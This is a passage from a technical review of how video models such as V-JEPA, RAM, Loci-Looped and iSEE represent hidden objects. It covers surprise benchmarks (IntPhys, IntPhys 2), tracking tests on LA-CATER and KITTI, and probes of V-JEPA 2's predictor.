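IntPhys uses simple simulated scenes to test permanence, constancy of shape and continuity of motion. Its videos come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. A set about permanence might show a ball that goes behind a screen and is still there when the screen drops, an empty stage that stays empty, a ball that vanishes, and a ball that appears from nowhere. A model whose error was always higher, or always lower, when a ball was in view would gain on some comparisons and lose equally on others.

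V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated benchmark, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. Untrained networks of the same design scored close to 50% on IntPhys, which is chance, so V-JEPA learned to tell these videos apart through training. The untrained networks did somewhat better than chance on GRASP, probably because its pairs differ in superficial ways.

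VideoMAEv2 did little better than an untrained network, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models have no prediction error for video, so Garrido and colleagues tested them differently, showing them both videos in each pair and asking which was impossible. Gemini declined to choose in 10–15% of cases, which counted as errors.

Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's advantage to prediction in a learned latent space. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 supports this only weakly, because the two models also differ in their training data. Later results in *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) further complicate this explanation. Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which predicts compressed codes designed for reconstructing pixels, scored 85% on the original IntPhys. V-JEPA 2, which predicts in a learned latent space like V-JEPA but was trained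 on far more video, scored only slightly higher, at 87%.

The experiments in which Garrido and colleagues varied V-JEPA itself are more informative, since they changed one thing at a time.

- **Masking.** Hiding scattered patches at random, in place of large blocks, cost only about five points on IntPhys. On ordinary video classification the same change cost about 20.
- **Source of video.** A model trained only on tutorial videos such as cooking lessons did best. One trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored close to chance.
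- **Amount of video.** With 128 hours of tutorials, repeated many times to keep the amount of training equal, a model still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property.
- **Size.** A model with 115 million parameters scored over 85%.

V-JEPA's results were uneven across physical properties. Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller version and compared them with 20 untrained networks. On permanence, the trained copies averaged 86% on IntPhys, 71% on GRASP and 72% on InfLevel-lab, all well above the untrained networks. On GRASP, they also did well on support (98%) and gravity (75%), but did not significantly outperform the untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity (objects cannot pass through each other) or collision (a struck object should move). They also showed no significant advantage on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab, where the model would have had to remember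 an earlier clip showing, for instance, whether a cup had a bottom.

Solidity and collision both involve contact between objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such contacts may be too rare in the training videos or too quick for the model's frame rate, or that learning about them may require a model that can act. This weakness also affects comparisons with infants, because the rotating-screen test relies on solidity to detect permanence. Its impossible event is impossible only because the screen passes through the box, so V-JEPA would presumably fail the test even if it kept track of the box. Researchers have measured permanence in V-JEPA using objects that vanish or appear, which is a different and probably easier test.

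Garrido and colleagues conclude from their results that object knowledge doesn't have to be built in. This is compatible with the chick experiments, because the conclusion is about what can be learned, while those experiments concern where one animal's knowledge came from. How strong the claim is depends on what a high score on pairs of possible and impossible events means.

### Pairs and single videos

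An impossible event changes V-JEPA's prediction error, or surprise, very little. On the permanence videos in IntPhys, an impossible video had an average surprise about 0.008 higher than its matching possible video, on a total of roughly 0.57. Average surprise varied more than this among the possible videos, with a standard deviation of 0.016, because some scenes are harder to predict. Subtracting the possible video's surprise from that of its impossible match removes the difficulty of the scene and leaves the effect of the event, which is otherwise easily lost in the variation.

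Garrido and colleagues tested both conditions on the benchmark's private test set. For single videos, they used the highest surprise in each video, which worked better for their largest model than the average did. The error rate there is the chance that a randomly chosen possible video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen impossible one, so 50% again means guessing. These are the error rates when the violation happened out of sight:

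| Test | V-JEPA, largest version | V-JEPA, smaller version | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence, pairs | 0.6% | 1.8% | 15% |
| Permanence, single videos | 28% | 48% | 30% |
| Continuity, pairs | 0.2% | 3.3% | 40% |
| Continuity, single videos | 44% | 49% | 47% |

The smaller version almost never chose the wrong video from a matched pair, but its peak surprise was almost useless for telling whether a single video contained a hidden violation. The largest version judged single videos about as well as people did, but both did badly.

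V-JEPA's high score on pairs means that its error must depend on whether the later frames fit the earlier ones, because the sets of four cancel out a general reaction to balls or empty stages. Untrained networks score close to 50%, so V-JEPA must have learned this dependence from video. But the score doesn't show that the model could flag an impossible event without a matched video, and outside a benchmark there normally isn't one. It also doesn't show that the model represents where a hidden object is. A model that encoded only the presence of a ball in the scene could pass many permanence pairs without representing the ball's position.

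The extra error may not come from an expectation about the hidden object. In the formula for surprise, the target encoder E′ processes the whole window, including the frames the predictor has already received. If a ball vanishes in the middle, the unusual sequence may lead E′ to produce unusual descriptions of the later frames, which would increase the error whatever the predictor had inferred about the ball. Prediction error can't distinguish this effect from a real expectation that the ball would return, so researchers have to examine the predictor's output directly. When Xie and Alanwar did so for V-JEPA 2, which gets 87% of IntPhys pairs right, they found that within 0.3 seconds the output indicated that a hidden moving object was absent.

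### Longer occlusions in realistic scenes

By 2025, V-JEPA's score on IntPhys was close to the maximum. Bordes and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the V-JEPA study, built a harder version called IntPhys 2. It contains 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, with realistic lighting, shadows and textures, and tests object permanence, shape constancy, continuity and solidity. Objects go out of view behind other things or when the camera turns away, and they stay hidden longer than in earlier benchmarks.

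The videos again come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should bounce off it, and rolling straight through is impossible. If there is no brick, the ball should roll straight on, and a sudden change of direction is impossible. Each motion is possible in one scene and impossible in the other, so the motion alone doesn't determine whether a video is possible.

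Bordes and colleagues reported these accuracies in August 2025, before the current generation of models:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% | 55% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% | 56% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85% | 49% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| People | – | 96% | 92% |

These figures understate the gap between people and models. People judged one video at a time, by majority vote among three viewers, while the video predictors could compare matched videos. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues also kept the best of about a dozen settings for each model. When the predictors judged single videos, their accuracy stayed close to chance.

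Permanence was among the easier properties. V-JEPA reached 63% on it with a fixed camera and 68% with a moving one, while people scored at least 99%. Bordes and colleagues warn that these subsets are small and that the scores may be partly due to luck.

They think memory is one important reason for the drop from the original IntPhys. A model that processes 16 frames at a time can cover either a short window with smooth motion or a longer one in which objects jump from frame to frame. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the same benchmark also added realistic backgrounds and new kinds of event. The high scores on the original IntPhys evidently depended on conditions that don't hold in general, and nobody has yet separated the effects of those conditions.

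### Training on what a child sees

The models may have been trained on the wrong videos. Infants see the same few rooms for months, from their own point of view, rather than edited cooking lessons. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, therefore trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for about two hours a week.

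The resulting model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, exactly chance. Su and colleagues' comparison models did hardly better. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. A VideoMAE model trained on the same head-camera footage scored 53%, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. The last model came from Garrido and colleagues' experiments on the amount of training video, where 128 hours was enough to score over 70% on every property of the original IntPhys.

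Su and colleagues conclude that neither more video nor more childlike video is likely to be enough for current architectures. The title in the NeurIPS programme was firmer, *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, but the softer wording suits the evidence better. When every model scores within a few points of chance, the test can't show which training videos are best. The original IntPhys might have revealed a difference between head-camera footage and tutorials, but they report only IntPhys 2.

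The footage is also a poor match for an infant's experience. A five-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours of visual experience, three times as much as the whole dataset. The recordings begin when the children were six months old, and if Baillargeon is right, infants already have object permanence by then. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is much smaller than a child's experience and leaves out the child's own movements. Children may learn physics partly by relating what they do to what they see, and a model that receives only video cannot learn this way.

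### Low-level cues and mirror images

Infant researchers worried that infants might look longer at impossible events for some simpler reason than understanding physics, and the same worry applies to a model's prediction error. An object that teleports breaks the rule that objects move continuously, but it also moves in a way that almost never occurs in ordinary video. A model could have a high error only because that motion is rare.

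Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tried to separate the two by flipping some whole videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, turning some upside down and playing some backwards. They designed all three changes to preserve the low-level statistics of motion. A left-right flip also preserves the physics, since a ball can roll either way. Turning a video upside down makes objects fall upwards, and playing one backwards can make a ball speed up with nothing pushing it. A model whose surprise reflects physics should therefore have a higher error on upside-down and reversed videos than on the originals, but not on mirror images.

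On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise followed this pattern. On IntPhys it did the opposite, rising for mirrored videos but not for upside-down or reversed ones. The missing rise may be partly because gravity and momentum matter little in some IntPhys scenes. A ball rolling at constant speed, for example, looks just as natural in reverse. The rise for mirrored videos is harder to justify, because no law of physics distinguishes left from right in these scenes.

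Hu and colleagues' results show that V-JEPA's surprise on IntPhys scenes can rise when nothing impossible has happened. They don't show that V-JEPA gets its IntPhys pairs right using low-level cues, since a mirror image is not one of the benchmark's violations. Hu and colleagues have so far published these results only as a conference abstract, which doesn't give effect sizes, and the tests concern gravity and inertia more than hidden objects.

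## Tracking tests: locating hidden objects without labels

A surprise test can show that a model's error rises when a hidden object fails to reappear, but not where the model placed the object while it was hidden. In a tracking test, the model gives the object's position in every frame, including those where the object is out of sight, and a program compares each position with the true one. Ordinary footage contains no record of where a hidden object was, so most evidence from tracking tests comes from rendered scenes.

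### LA-CATER and trackers trained with labels

Shamsian and colleagues made LA-CATER by generating about 14,000 ten-second videos with the 3D program Blender. Each shows five to ten cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones moving on a plain surface. The target is always a small golden sphere, and a cone may cover it and slide away with it inside. Blender's record of the scene gives the target's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses it in the image, even in frames where the target is completely hidden.

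The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal squares that coincide score 1. Sliding one sideways by half its width lowers the score to 0.33, and sliding it by about four-fifths lowers the score to 0.1. Researchers report either the average IoU or the share of frames on which it exceeds a threshold.

OPNet, the network that Shamsian and colleagues trained on these labels, is now mainly of historical interest. A standard detector first finds the boxes of all visible objects. A recurrent network then weights each object, which in effect chooses the one to follow, and a second recurrent network turns the weighted boxes into a position for the target. The training labels gave only the target's position, not which cone it was under. OPNet's average IoU was 79 out of 100 on occluded frames, 77 on contained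 ones and 56 on carried ones. A hand-written rule that follows the object nearest to where the target vanished also scored 56 on carried frames. When OPNet received perfect boxes instead of the detector's, its score on carried frames rose to 76, so many of its errors came from the detector.

The version trained with labels only for visible frames scored 27.5 on carried frames. Its extra loss for hidden frames penalised any change in the predicted position from one frame to the next, so the network learned to leave the target where it had vanished. This worked well for occluded targets (82) but could not work for a target that a cone carries off.

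Tokmakov and colleagues removed that assumption in their model RAM, short for "random walk along memory". A recurrent network combines the frames so far into a grid of feature vectors. The similarity between a vector on one frame and its neighbours on the next gives the probability of moving from one grid cell to another. All the probability starts in the cell where the object was first visible, and the model multiplies it by these transition probabilities frame after frame:

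Xₜ = X₀ A₁ A₂ … Aₜ

Here Aₜ is the table of transition probabilities into frame t, and Xₜ(p) is the resulting probability that the object is at position p. Training reduces −log Xₜ(p) at the true position p, but only on frames where the object is visible. During an occlusion, the probability can take any route that ends where the object reappears, and training makes such routes more likely. RAM learned this way that an object under a cone moves with the cone. Without any labels for hidden positions, it averaged 63 on carried frames, seven points more than OPNet. In a version of LA-CATER with a moving camera, it scored 52 to OPNet's 31.

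RAM needs boxes and identities on visible frames. Models that don't use these labels have to find the objects themselves, and most of them use slots.

### Why a slot loses a hidden object

Locatello and colleagues designed slot attention for single still images. Video models adapted it by starting each frame with the slots from the frame before. The image arrives as feature vectors, one for each small patch. Let hₙ be the vector for patch n and sⱼ the current content of slot j. Each round has three steps. The first divides each patch among the slots:

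Aₙⱼ = exp(mₙⱼ) / Σₗ exp(mₙₗ), with mₙⱼ = f(hₙ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

The sum runs over all slots l, f and q are learned linear maps, and D is the length of the vectors that they produce. The second step rescales each slot's shares so that they add up to one over all patches i:

Wₙⱼ = Aₙⱼ / Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

The third step averages the patches with these weights and feeds the result to a small recurrent network (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU), which combines it with the slot's old content:

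sⱼ ← GRU(Σₙ Wₙⱼ v(hₙ), sⱼ)

where v is another learned linear map. Locatello and colleagues chose a weighted average over a weighted sum because it made the method more stable. In a still image this does no harm, but in video the second step causes trouble.

Take an image with ten patches, one showing a ball and nine showing a screen and a table. The screen then slides across the ball. With made-up numbers, the slot that holds the ball might fare like this:

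| The ball's slot | Ball in view | Ball hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the patch where the ball is or was | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Share of each of the other nine patches | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total of its shares | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Part of the update that comes from the ball | 91% | 0% |
| Part that comes from the screen and table | 9% | 100% |

The total falls from 0.99 to 0.13, a clear sign that the ball is out of view. But the second step divides by that total, so the weights add up to one again and the slot receives a full-strength update made entirely of screen and table. If the recurrent network moves the slot 30% of the way towards its input on each frame, only 3% of the ball's description is left after ten frames. By then the slot resembles the screen or the table, so it takes larger shares of those patches, and a different slot may match the ball better when the ball reappears.

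In *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024) added a training term intended to make slots steadier. Their model, SlotContrast, has a lower loss when each slot is more similar to itself on the previous frame than to any other slot, in the same video or others processed alongside it. They suggest that a vanished object's slot could serve as a memory, because the decoder, which reconstructs the frame from the slots, can ignore a slot it doesn't need. On videos in which objects disappear completely, the overlap between predicted and true masks rose from 16% to 21%.

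That gain is modest, and the memory mostly fails in LA-CATER. Paudel and colleagues found that SlotContrast returned a reappearing target to its old slot after 32% of occlusions there. The extra term compares only neighbouring frames, so it may barely penalise a slot whose content changes gradually.

### Loci-Looped: a gate between prediction and observation

Traub and colleagues let their model ignore the image when it has nothing to offer. Loci-Looped represents each object by two codes, one for its appearance and one for its position, a division that it inherits from an earlier model, which *Learning What and Where* (2022) describes. On each frame, the encoder produces an observed version of each code, and the predictor has already produced an imagined version from the frame before. The model blends them:

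code = α × observed + (1 − α) × imagined

A small network sets α separately for each object and each code. Its inputs are the observed and imagined states, the object's previous position and an estimate of how much of the object is covered. The gate is α = max(0, tanh z), where z is the network's output, so α can be exactly zero. This matters because even a small α would gradually overwrite a hidden object's code. If α stayed at 0.1 while the encoder's output described only the screen, about a third of the original code would remain after ten frames.

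Training adds a penalty each time a gate opens, so the model relies mostly on its predictions even for objects in plain view. This gives it practice at working without observations. Traub and colleagues compared three penalty strengths in shorter training runs. The model successfully followed 77% of objects with the strongest penalty, 55% with a penalty one-tenth as strong, and 0% with one a hundredth as strong.

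The main tracking test used rendered videos in which objects move at constant speed behind a large screen and stay hidden for about ten frames. After full training, 97% of the Loci-Looped slots that had picked up an object before it went behind the screen were still within a tenth of the image's diagonal of that object when it left the scene. The figure was only 7% without the inner loop that carries predictions forward, and 44% when a fixed rule tied the gate to the measured degree of occlusion. The earlier model reached 38%, although its training included a term that directly rewarded keeping hidden objects. Traub and colleagues dropped that term for Loci-Looped. If an object never came out, Loci-Looped tended to represent it as stationary behind the screen until the screen fell over.

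Those objects moved in straight lines, and the model received an image of the empty background for each scene. LA-CATER is harder because objects change direction and cones carry them off. With a static camera, Loci-Looped located hidden targets less accurately than the simple rule of assuming they stay where they vanished. That rule is much less accurate with a moving camera, and Loci-Looped beat it there on contained and carried targets. No single background image fits a whole clip when the camera moves, so Paudel and colleagues supplied a new one for every frame. But training eventually collapsed, and they had to use the last version of the model saved before that.

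### iSEE: holding appearance and moving position

Paudel and colleagues published iSEE in October 2026. They built it on SlotContrast and made three changes, the first of which recovers the signal that slot attention throws away. On each frame, the program reads how much attention a slot receives before the frame has altered the slot, and divides it by the slot's own earlier peak:

êₜ = eₜ / (largest e on any earlier frame)

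In the ball example, the slot's largest share falls from 0.90 to 0.04, so the ratio is about 0.04. Comparing a slot with its own past avoids needing one threshold that suits every object and scene.

The program detects the start of an occlusion from the slot's attention around the place where it last had its object, because the slot's total attention can stay high if it shifts onto the object in front. If this local attention falls below half its earlier peak, the program freezes the slot's appearance. It detects the end of the occlusion from the slot's strongest attention anywhere in the image, since the object may reappear somewhere else. This has to rise above 90% of its peak, so that a brief view of one edge doesn't end the freeze.

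The second change splits each slot of 64 numbers into 60 for appearance and four for position. The position numbers come only from the coordinates of the patches. Ordinary DINOv2 features also encode where a patch lies in the image, so the appearance numbers come from a version that other researchers altered to remove its built-in code for location. This split lets the program hold a hidden ball's appearance fixed while its position keeps changing.

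The third change is a small network called the walker, which supplies that changing position. Like RAM, it spreads probability over patches and moves it from frame to frame towards patches with similar features. It starts from the patch where the object was last clearly visible. When a cup covers the ball, that patch shows the cup. As the cup slides away, the probability moves with it, because the most similar patch in the next frame is also on the cup. The walker also has a learned preference for certain shifts and a small recurrent memory, which could help it track a ball that keeps rolling behind a stationary screen.

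The walker's only training signal is the position where the slot recovers its object after the object reappears. RAM takes that position from a labelled box and identity. iSEE uses the frozen appearance to identify the returning object, then takes the slot's own position as the target. If the slot has matched the wrong object, the walker is trained on a wrong position.

How much of this counts as learned permanence is debatable. iSEE detects occlusions and freezes appearance using untrained rules with hand-set thresholds. Its slots were trained on clips of only about 0.6 seconds each, yet it can retain an object for many seconds because a frozen slot doesn't decay. So Paudel and colleagues built in the assumption that a hidden object still exists and looks the same. iSEE learns from video how to find objects, how to describe them and where they go while hidden.

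### Where the models put hidden targets

Paudel and colleagues scored each model by the share of hidden frames on which its box overlapped the true box by more than a threshold, and averaged this share over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3. They kept the thresholds low because iSEE's boxes come from a coarse grid of 37 by 37 patches. In the table, "frozen position" means iSEE's slot stays where its object was last visible.

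| | Occluded, static camera | Contained, static | Carried, static | Occluded, moving camera | Contained, moving | Carried, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM (boxes and identities) | 73.8 | 86.7 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 87.4 | 81.1 |
| iSEE (no labels) | 80.5 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 54.4 | 51.6 | 46.3 |
| Loci-Looped | 56.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 49.5 | 51.8 | 37.9 |
| Frozen position | 57.8 | 56.8 | 41.9 | 51.4 | 32.2 | 13.6 |
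| SlotContrast (no labels) | 8.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

With a static camera, iSEE comes close to the supervised tracker and follows carried targets almost as well as the others. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to follow hidden objects without position labels, at least in simple scenes and with persistence built into the model. The occluded score is a limited measure of motion tracking because it combines targets that keep moving while hidden with targets that stay still while something passes in front.

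When the camera moves, RAM keeps its accuracy, but iSEE loses 26 to 33 points and beats the frozen position by only three points on occluded frames. Paudel and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the encoder, which separates objects less cleanly in these videos and so gives the walker a poorer starting point. On carried frames, the walker still raises the score from 14 to 46.

The choice of test cases affects all these numbers. In 550 of the 695 suitable static-camera occlusions, the target moved less than ten pixels, so the frozen position would have been right. Paudel and colleagues scored only 50 of these, but all 145 in which the target moved at least that far. On a random sample, the frozen position would have scored much better. They also removed a step from RAM's published procedure. When a target had been still before it vanished, that step replaced the model's answer with the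 last visible box or a box on the nearest object. Removing it makes the comparison fairer to models without such rules, but RAM's scores here are not comparable with its original ones.

The methods' scores differ more when occlusions are longer. From the shortest occlusions to those of 100 frames or more, Loci-Looped's score falls from 69 to 37 and the frozen position's from 64 to 48, while iSEE's hardly changes (77 and 76). Loci-Looped scores higher than the frozen position on the shortest occlusions but lower on the longest, as would be expected if errors build up when a model keeps predicting from its own predictions.

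### Which slot the target returns to

Paudel and colleagues measured re-identification by checking whether the same slot held the target before and after an occlusion. For RAM, which has no slots, they checked whether the track kept its identity. The percentages for the static camera were as follows.

| Length of occlusion | RAM | iSEE | Loci-Looped | SlotContrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–1.0 s | 90.2 | 95.1 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
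| 1.0–2.1 s | 95.5 | 86.4 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| 2.1–4.2 s | 85.7 | 91.8 | 24.5 | 20.4 |
| 4.2 s or more | 88.7 | 77.5 | 25.4 | 23.9 |

SlotContrast loses most targets once an occlusion lasts longer than a second, which fits the explanation that the target's slot fills up with other content. With a moving camera, iSEE's success rate falls from 82% for the shortest occlusions to 64% for the longest, and SlotContrast's falls from 30% to 14%. Picking one of the 11 slots at random would be right 9% of the time.

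Paudel and colleagues also added the parts of iSEE one at a time, with a static camera.

| Version | Returned to the same slot | Correct position while hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 32.2% | 6.6% |
| + occlusion detection and hold | 77.6% | 19.6% |
| + separate appearance and position | 71.0% | 6.9% |
| + features without a location code | 82.0% | 30.1% |
| + walker | 86.3% | 80.9% |

Detecting and holding, which has no trained parameters, accounts for 45 of the 54 points gained in re-identification. Separating appearance from position made both scores worse until the location code was removed from the features. Presumably the "appearance" still contained the old position, so holding it fixed made it harder to track an object that had moved. About two-thirds of the gain in locating hidden targets came from the walker, which learns from reappearances.

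### Real traffic and known failures

The evidence from real video is much weaker. On KITTI, a set of driving videos, iSEE returned a car to its slot after 48.4% of occlusions, against 29.0% for SlotContrast and 87.1% for RAM. Paudel and colleagues found only 39 occlusions of cars, and the percentages match 15, 9 and 27 successes out of 31. If so, iSEE's lead over SlotContrast rests on six occlusions, none longer than 2.2 seconds. The models also saw only a crop around the car, which removed much of the surrounding traffic.

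Thirty-nine occlusions were too few to train the walker, so Paudel and colleagues made artificial ones. They chose short stretches in which a car was visible, replaced its patches with features from elsewhere in the frame, and trained the walker to arrive at the car's position afterwards. They scored these occlusions only on whether the car got its slot back, not on whether the walker put it in the right place while it was hidden.

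Some of the failures happen because objects look alike. While a car is hidden, its slot can switch to a similar-looking car, and the program may end the hold before the right car has returned. LA-CATER doesn't reveal this weakness because no two objects in a video are identical, whereas many cars in traffic look nearly the same.

Other failures start before the occlusion. If a slot isn't on the target when the target disappears, the program holds the wrong appearance and the walker follows the wrong object. Even with the right slot, the walker sometimes goes the wrong way or doesn't match the target in moving or staying still. Hidden objects also keep their slots, and the number of slots is fixed, so a long scene in which many objects disappear could leave none for new arrivals.

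### A planning demonstration

A separate position code can also be used for planning, where a world model has to represent which changes result from an action. Ordinary video doesn't record actions, so Paudel and colleagues treat the change in a slot's position between two frames as the action. They trained a predictor that takes the slots from 14 frames, together with each object's next displacement, and outputs the slots for the next frame.

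They tested it on MOVi-C, which has rendered videos of everyday objects falling onto photographic backgrounds, and had it predict the next ten frames. They scored the predicted masks out of 100 for how closely they matched the true division of the picture into objects. The predictor reached 74.5, close to the 78.4 that iSEE gets when given the real frames. The same predictor, using SlotContrast's slots and the change in the whole slot as the action, scored 66.6, compared with 76.0 for SlotContrast given the real frames.

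For planning, they set a goal, such as arranging a scene's objects into a star, and adjusted the displacements step by step to reduce the predicted distance from the goal. Over 20 videos, the average distance fell from 25.1 to 5.2 pixels in images 128 pixels across. This all happened inside the model, with no robot carrying out the plans, and the "actions" specify where each object should move but not what would push it there. The demonstration suggests that the position code can be used for control, but it didn't test planning around hidden objects.

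### What a tracking score leaves out

Every occlusion that Paudel and colleagues scored ended with the target back in view, so their test doesn't penalize a model that always expects hidden objects to return. iSEE's program holds a slot until its attention recovers, so it would presumably keep a slot indefinitely for an object that has left for good. Surprise tests include objects that fail to come back, but they don't require the model to give a position, so the same model can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.

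A tracking score also reduces the model's output to a single box, so a model that gave the right place a 51% probability would score the same as one that gave it 99%. In one synthetic driving video, a yellow car begins to turn right just before an ambulance hides it. RAM's probability map kept both possibilities, that the car had gone straight on and that it had completed the turn. This is much closer to a proper belief state than a single position would be, but RAM then reports only the most probable position. iSEE's walker reports an average around the peak of its distribution.

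Position labels for hidden objects have a similar drawback. Tokmakov and colleagues trained one version of RAM on the true positions of hidden objects in synthetic driving video, and it did worse than the version trained without them (71.1 against 72.0 on their tracking measure). They argue that such labels mark one outcome as correct when the footage allowed several. The difference is small, but the extra labels brought no benefit.

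Loci-Looped carries forward only one imagined state for each object, and Traub and colleagues say that future versions should represent several possible continuations. RAM makes some use of its uncertainty by dropping a hidden object when its highest probability falls below a threshold, but this is sensible only if the probabilities are accurate. That would be easy to check in rendered scenes, where an object's true position is available even in frames where it is hidden. A benchmark could score the probability that a model gave to the true position, or test whether targets are in the regions to which the model assigns 80% about 80% of the time. The LA-CATER scores do neither, so a model could score highly and still be just as confident when it has lost the target as when it is tracking it correctly.

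## Probes of internal state: what a model still represents once an object is hidden

A tracking test needs a model that outputs positions. V-JEPA 2 and most other general video models do not, so researchers use probes to read their latent states instead. Many probes are simple classifiers. A researcher records a model's latent states for many labelled scenes, then trains a classifier to predict the label from them, such as whether a box contains a ball. If the classifier works on new scenes, the latent states contain that information in a form that can be decoded, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to alter the latent state and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

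### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden region

Xie and Alanwar probed V-JEPA 2's predictor directly, without training a classifier. They rendered scenes at 7.5 frames per second in which a ball rolls along a straight row at constant speed, with up to four rectangles drifting above it. Each scene has one version in which the ball keeps rolling and another in which it vanishes halfway through. The two versions are identical until the ball vanishes, and afterwards they differ only within the band where it travels.

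Nothing in the scene covers the ball in the basic test. The program simply withholds the band from the model once the two versions diverge. The measurement has four steps:

1. The encoder processes the frames without the missing band. The ball is in view for about half a second before the band disappears.
2. The predictor infers a latent description ẑ of the missing band.
3. The same encoder processes both complete versions, giving two reference descriptions, z_present and z_absent.
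4. The program compares ẑ with the two references at the place where the ball should be. The scene counts as "present" if ẑ is closer to z_present.

The program repeats the comparison for each pair of frames (every 0.27 seconds). The score at each step is the share of 60 scenes in which the object counts as present, not a probability that the model assigns.

A yes-or-no decision doesn't show how close the two distances were, so Xie and Alanwar also report a signed distance:

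e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

The value e is positive when the prediction ẑ is closer to the reference with the ball present than to the one with it absent, and zero when ẑ is equally far from both. If ẑ is 0.48 from the present reference and 0.50 from the absent one, and the references are 0.40 apart, then e is 0.05.

Chance is 50%, but a model with no memory would usually score much lower, because it would tend to predict plain background, which is closer to the world without a ball. Two controls measure this bias. The never-shown control uses the same mask on scenes that never contained a ball. In the exit control, a ball rolls out of the frame just as the mask begins, so the earlier frames show a ball but give no evidence that one is in the band. A high score is evidence of memory only if it is well above the scores on these controls.

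### How long V-JEPA 2 keeps the ball

Xie and Alanwar tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2, which from smallest to largest are ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g. The table gives the share of scenes in which the ball counted as present, by time since it was last visible.

| | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball, ViT-L | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving ball, ViT-H | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
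| Moving ball, ViT-g | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Moving ball, ViT-H, never-shown control | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Stationary ball, ViT-L | 95% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Stationary ball, ViT-H | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Stationary ball, ViT-g | 100% | 12% | 27% | 3% |
| Stationary ball, ViT-H, never-shown control | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |

For ViT-H, the score for a moving ball falls from 92% to 0% in a single step. A stationary ball scores higher, but from 0.53 seconds onwards it still counts as present in an average of only 41% of scenes for ViT-H, 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. Copying the description of the last visible frame would have scored 97–98%, so the predictor retains less than simple copying would.

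Xie and Alanwar tested whether the scores for moving balls were low because the predicted ball stayed where it was last seen. They added a third reference world, in which the ball stops at that point. From 0.8 seconds onwards, the prediction was closest to the world with no ball in 60–97% of cases.

The hidden ball still leaves a weak trace in ViT-H's predictions. When ViT-H's score drops from 92% to 0%, the signed distance moves only from +0.014 to −0.030, while the never-shown control is at −0.094. Another measure places each prediction on a line from the world without the ball (0) to the world with it (1). Half a second after the ball disappears, ViT-H's prediction is at 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the never-shown control and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. After almost three seconds, ViT-H's prediction is still at 0.33. The exit control stays close to the never-shown control, so the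 trace depends on where the ball should be, not just on a ball having been in the scene.

This makes it harder to say exactly what V-JEPA 2 has lost. The output of a predictor trained on absolute error could be read as "absent" even if the predictor assigned a 40% probability to the ball still being there. Xie and Alanwar report the yes-or-no decision first because it reflects what a program reading the predictor's output would find. They suggest calibrating the measures on a predictor whose correct belief state is known, but they haven't done this.

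### Filling gaps from their surroundings

If the predictor fills a gap mainly from what surrounds it at the same instant, later frames should not help much either. Xie and Alanwar tested this by leaving the band visible for the last four frames, so that the ball came back into view. A system that used the sightings before and after the gap could place the ball in between. V-JEPA 2's prediction changed only at the last hidden step, just before the ball reappeared, where the score rose from 0% to 15%.

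They also made the test more like V-JEPA 2's training by masking the area ahead of the ball in every frame and letting the ball approach it for 2.1 seconds. ViT-H then scored 52% at 0.27 seconds and 30% at 0.53 seconds. When they also hid a random 90% of the remaining surroundings, roughly the proportion hidden in training, ViT-H kept the ball in 87–95% of scenes up to 1.1 seconds, after which the figure fell to 27%. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

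The ViT-H result therefore depends on how much scenery the model can copy. But this doesn't prove that the training masks caused it to lose the object. When Xie and Alanwar trained a predictor on synthetic scenes using only masks that lasted the whole clip, it kept representing a moving ball for 1.6 seconds.

### Readable in the encoder, missing from the prediction

In a second set of scenes, a visible, opaque box closed over the ball and then either stayed put or moved along the row. In clips where the box moved and never opened, a classifier using the encoder's representation of the box identified with 91–100% accuracy whether it contained a ball, for the full 3.5 seconds tested. The encoder processes the whole window at once, including the frames before the box closed, so this result shows that information from those frames reaches the representation of the box, but not that the encoder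 could retain information about the ball from one window to the next.

The predictor had to fill in the inside of the box when it opened. For a moving box, ViT-H's prediction counted as containing the ball in 5% of scenes after half a second, 2% after one second and none after two. For a stationary box, the figure was never above 17%.

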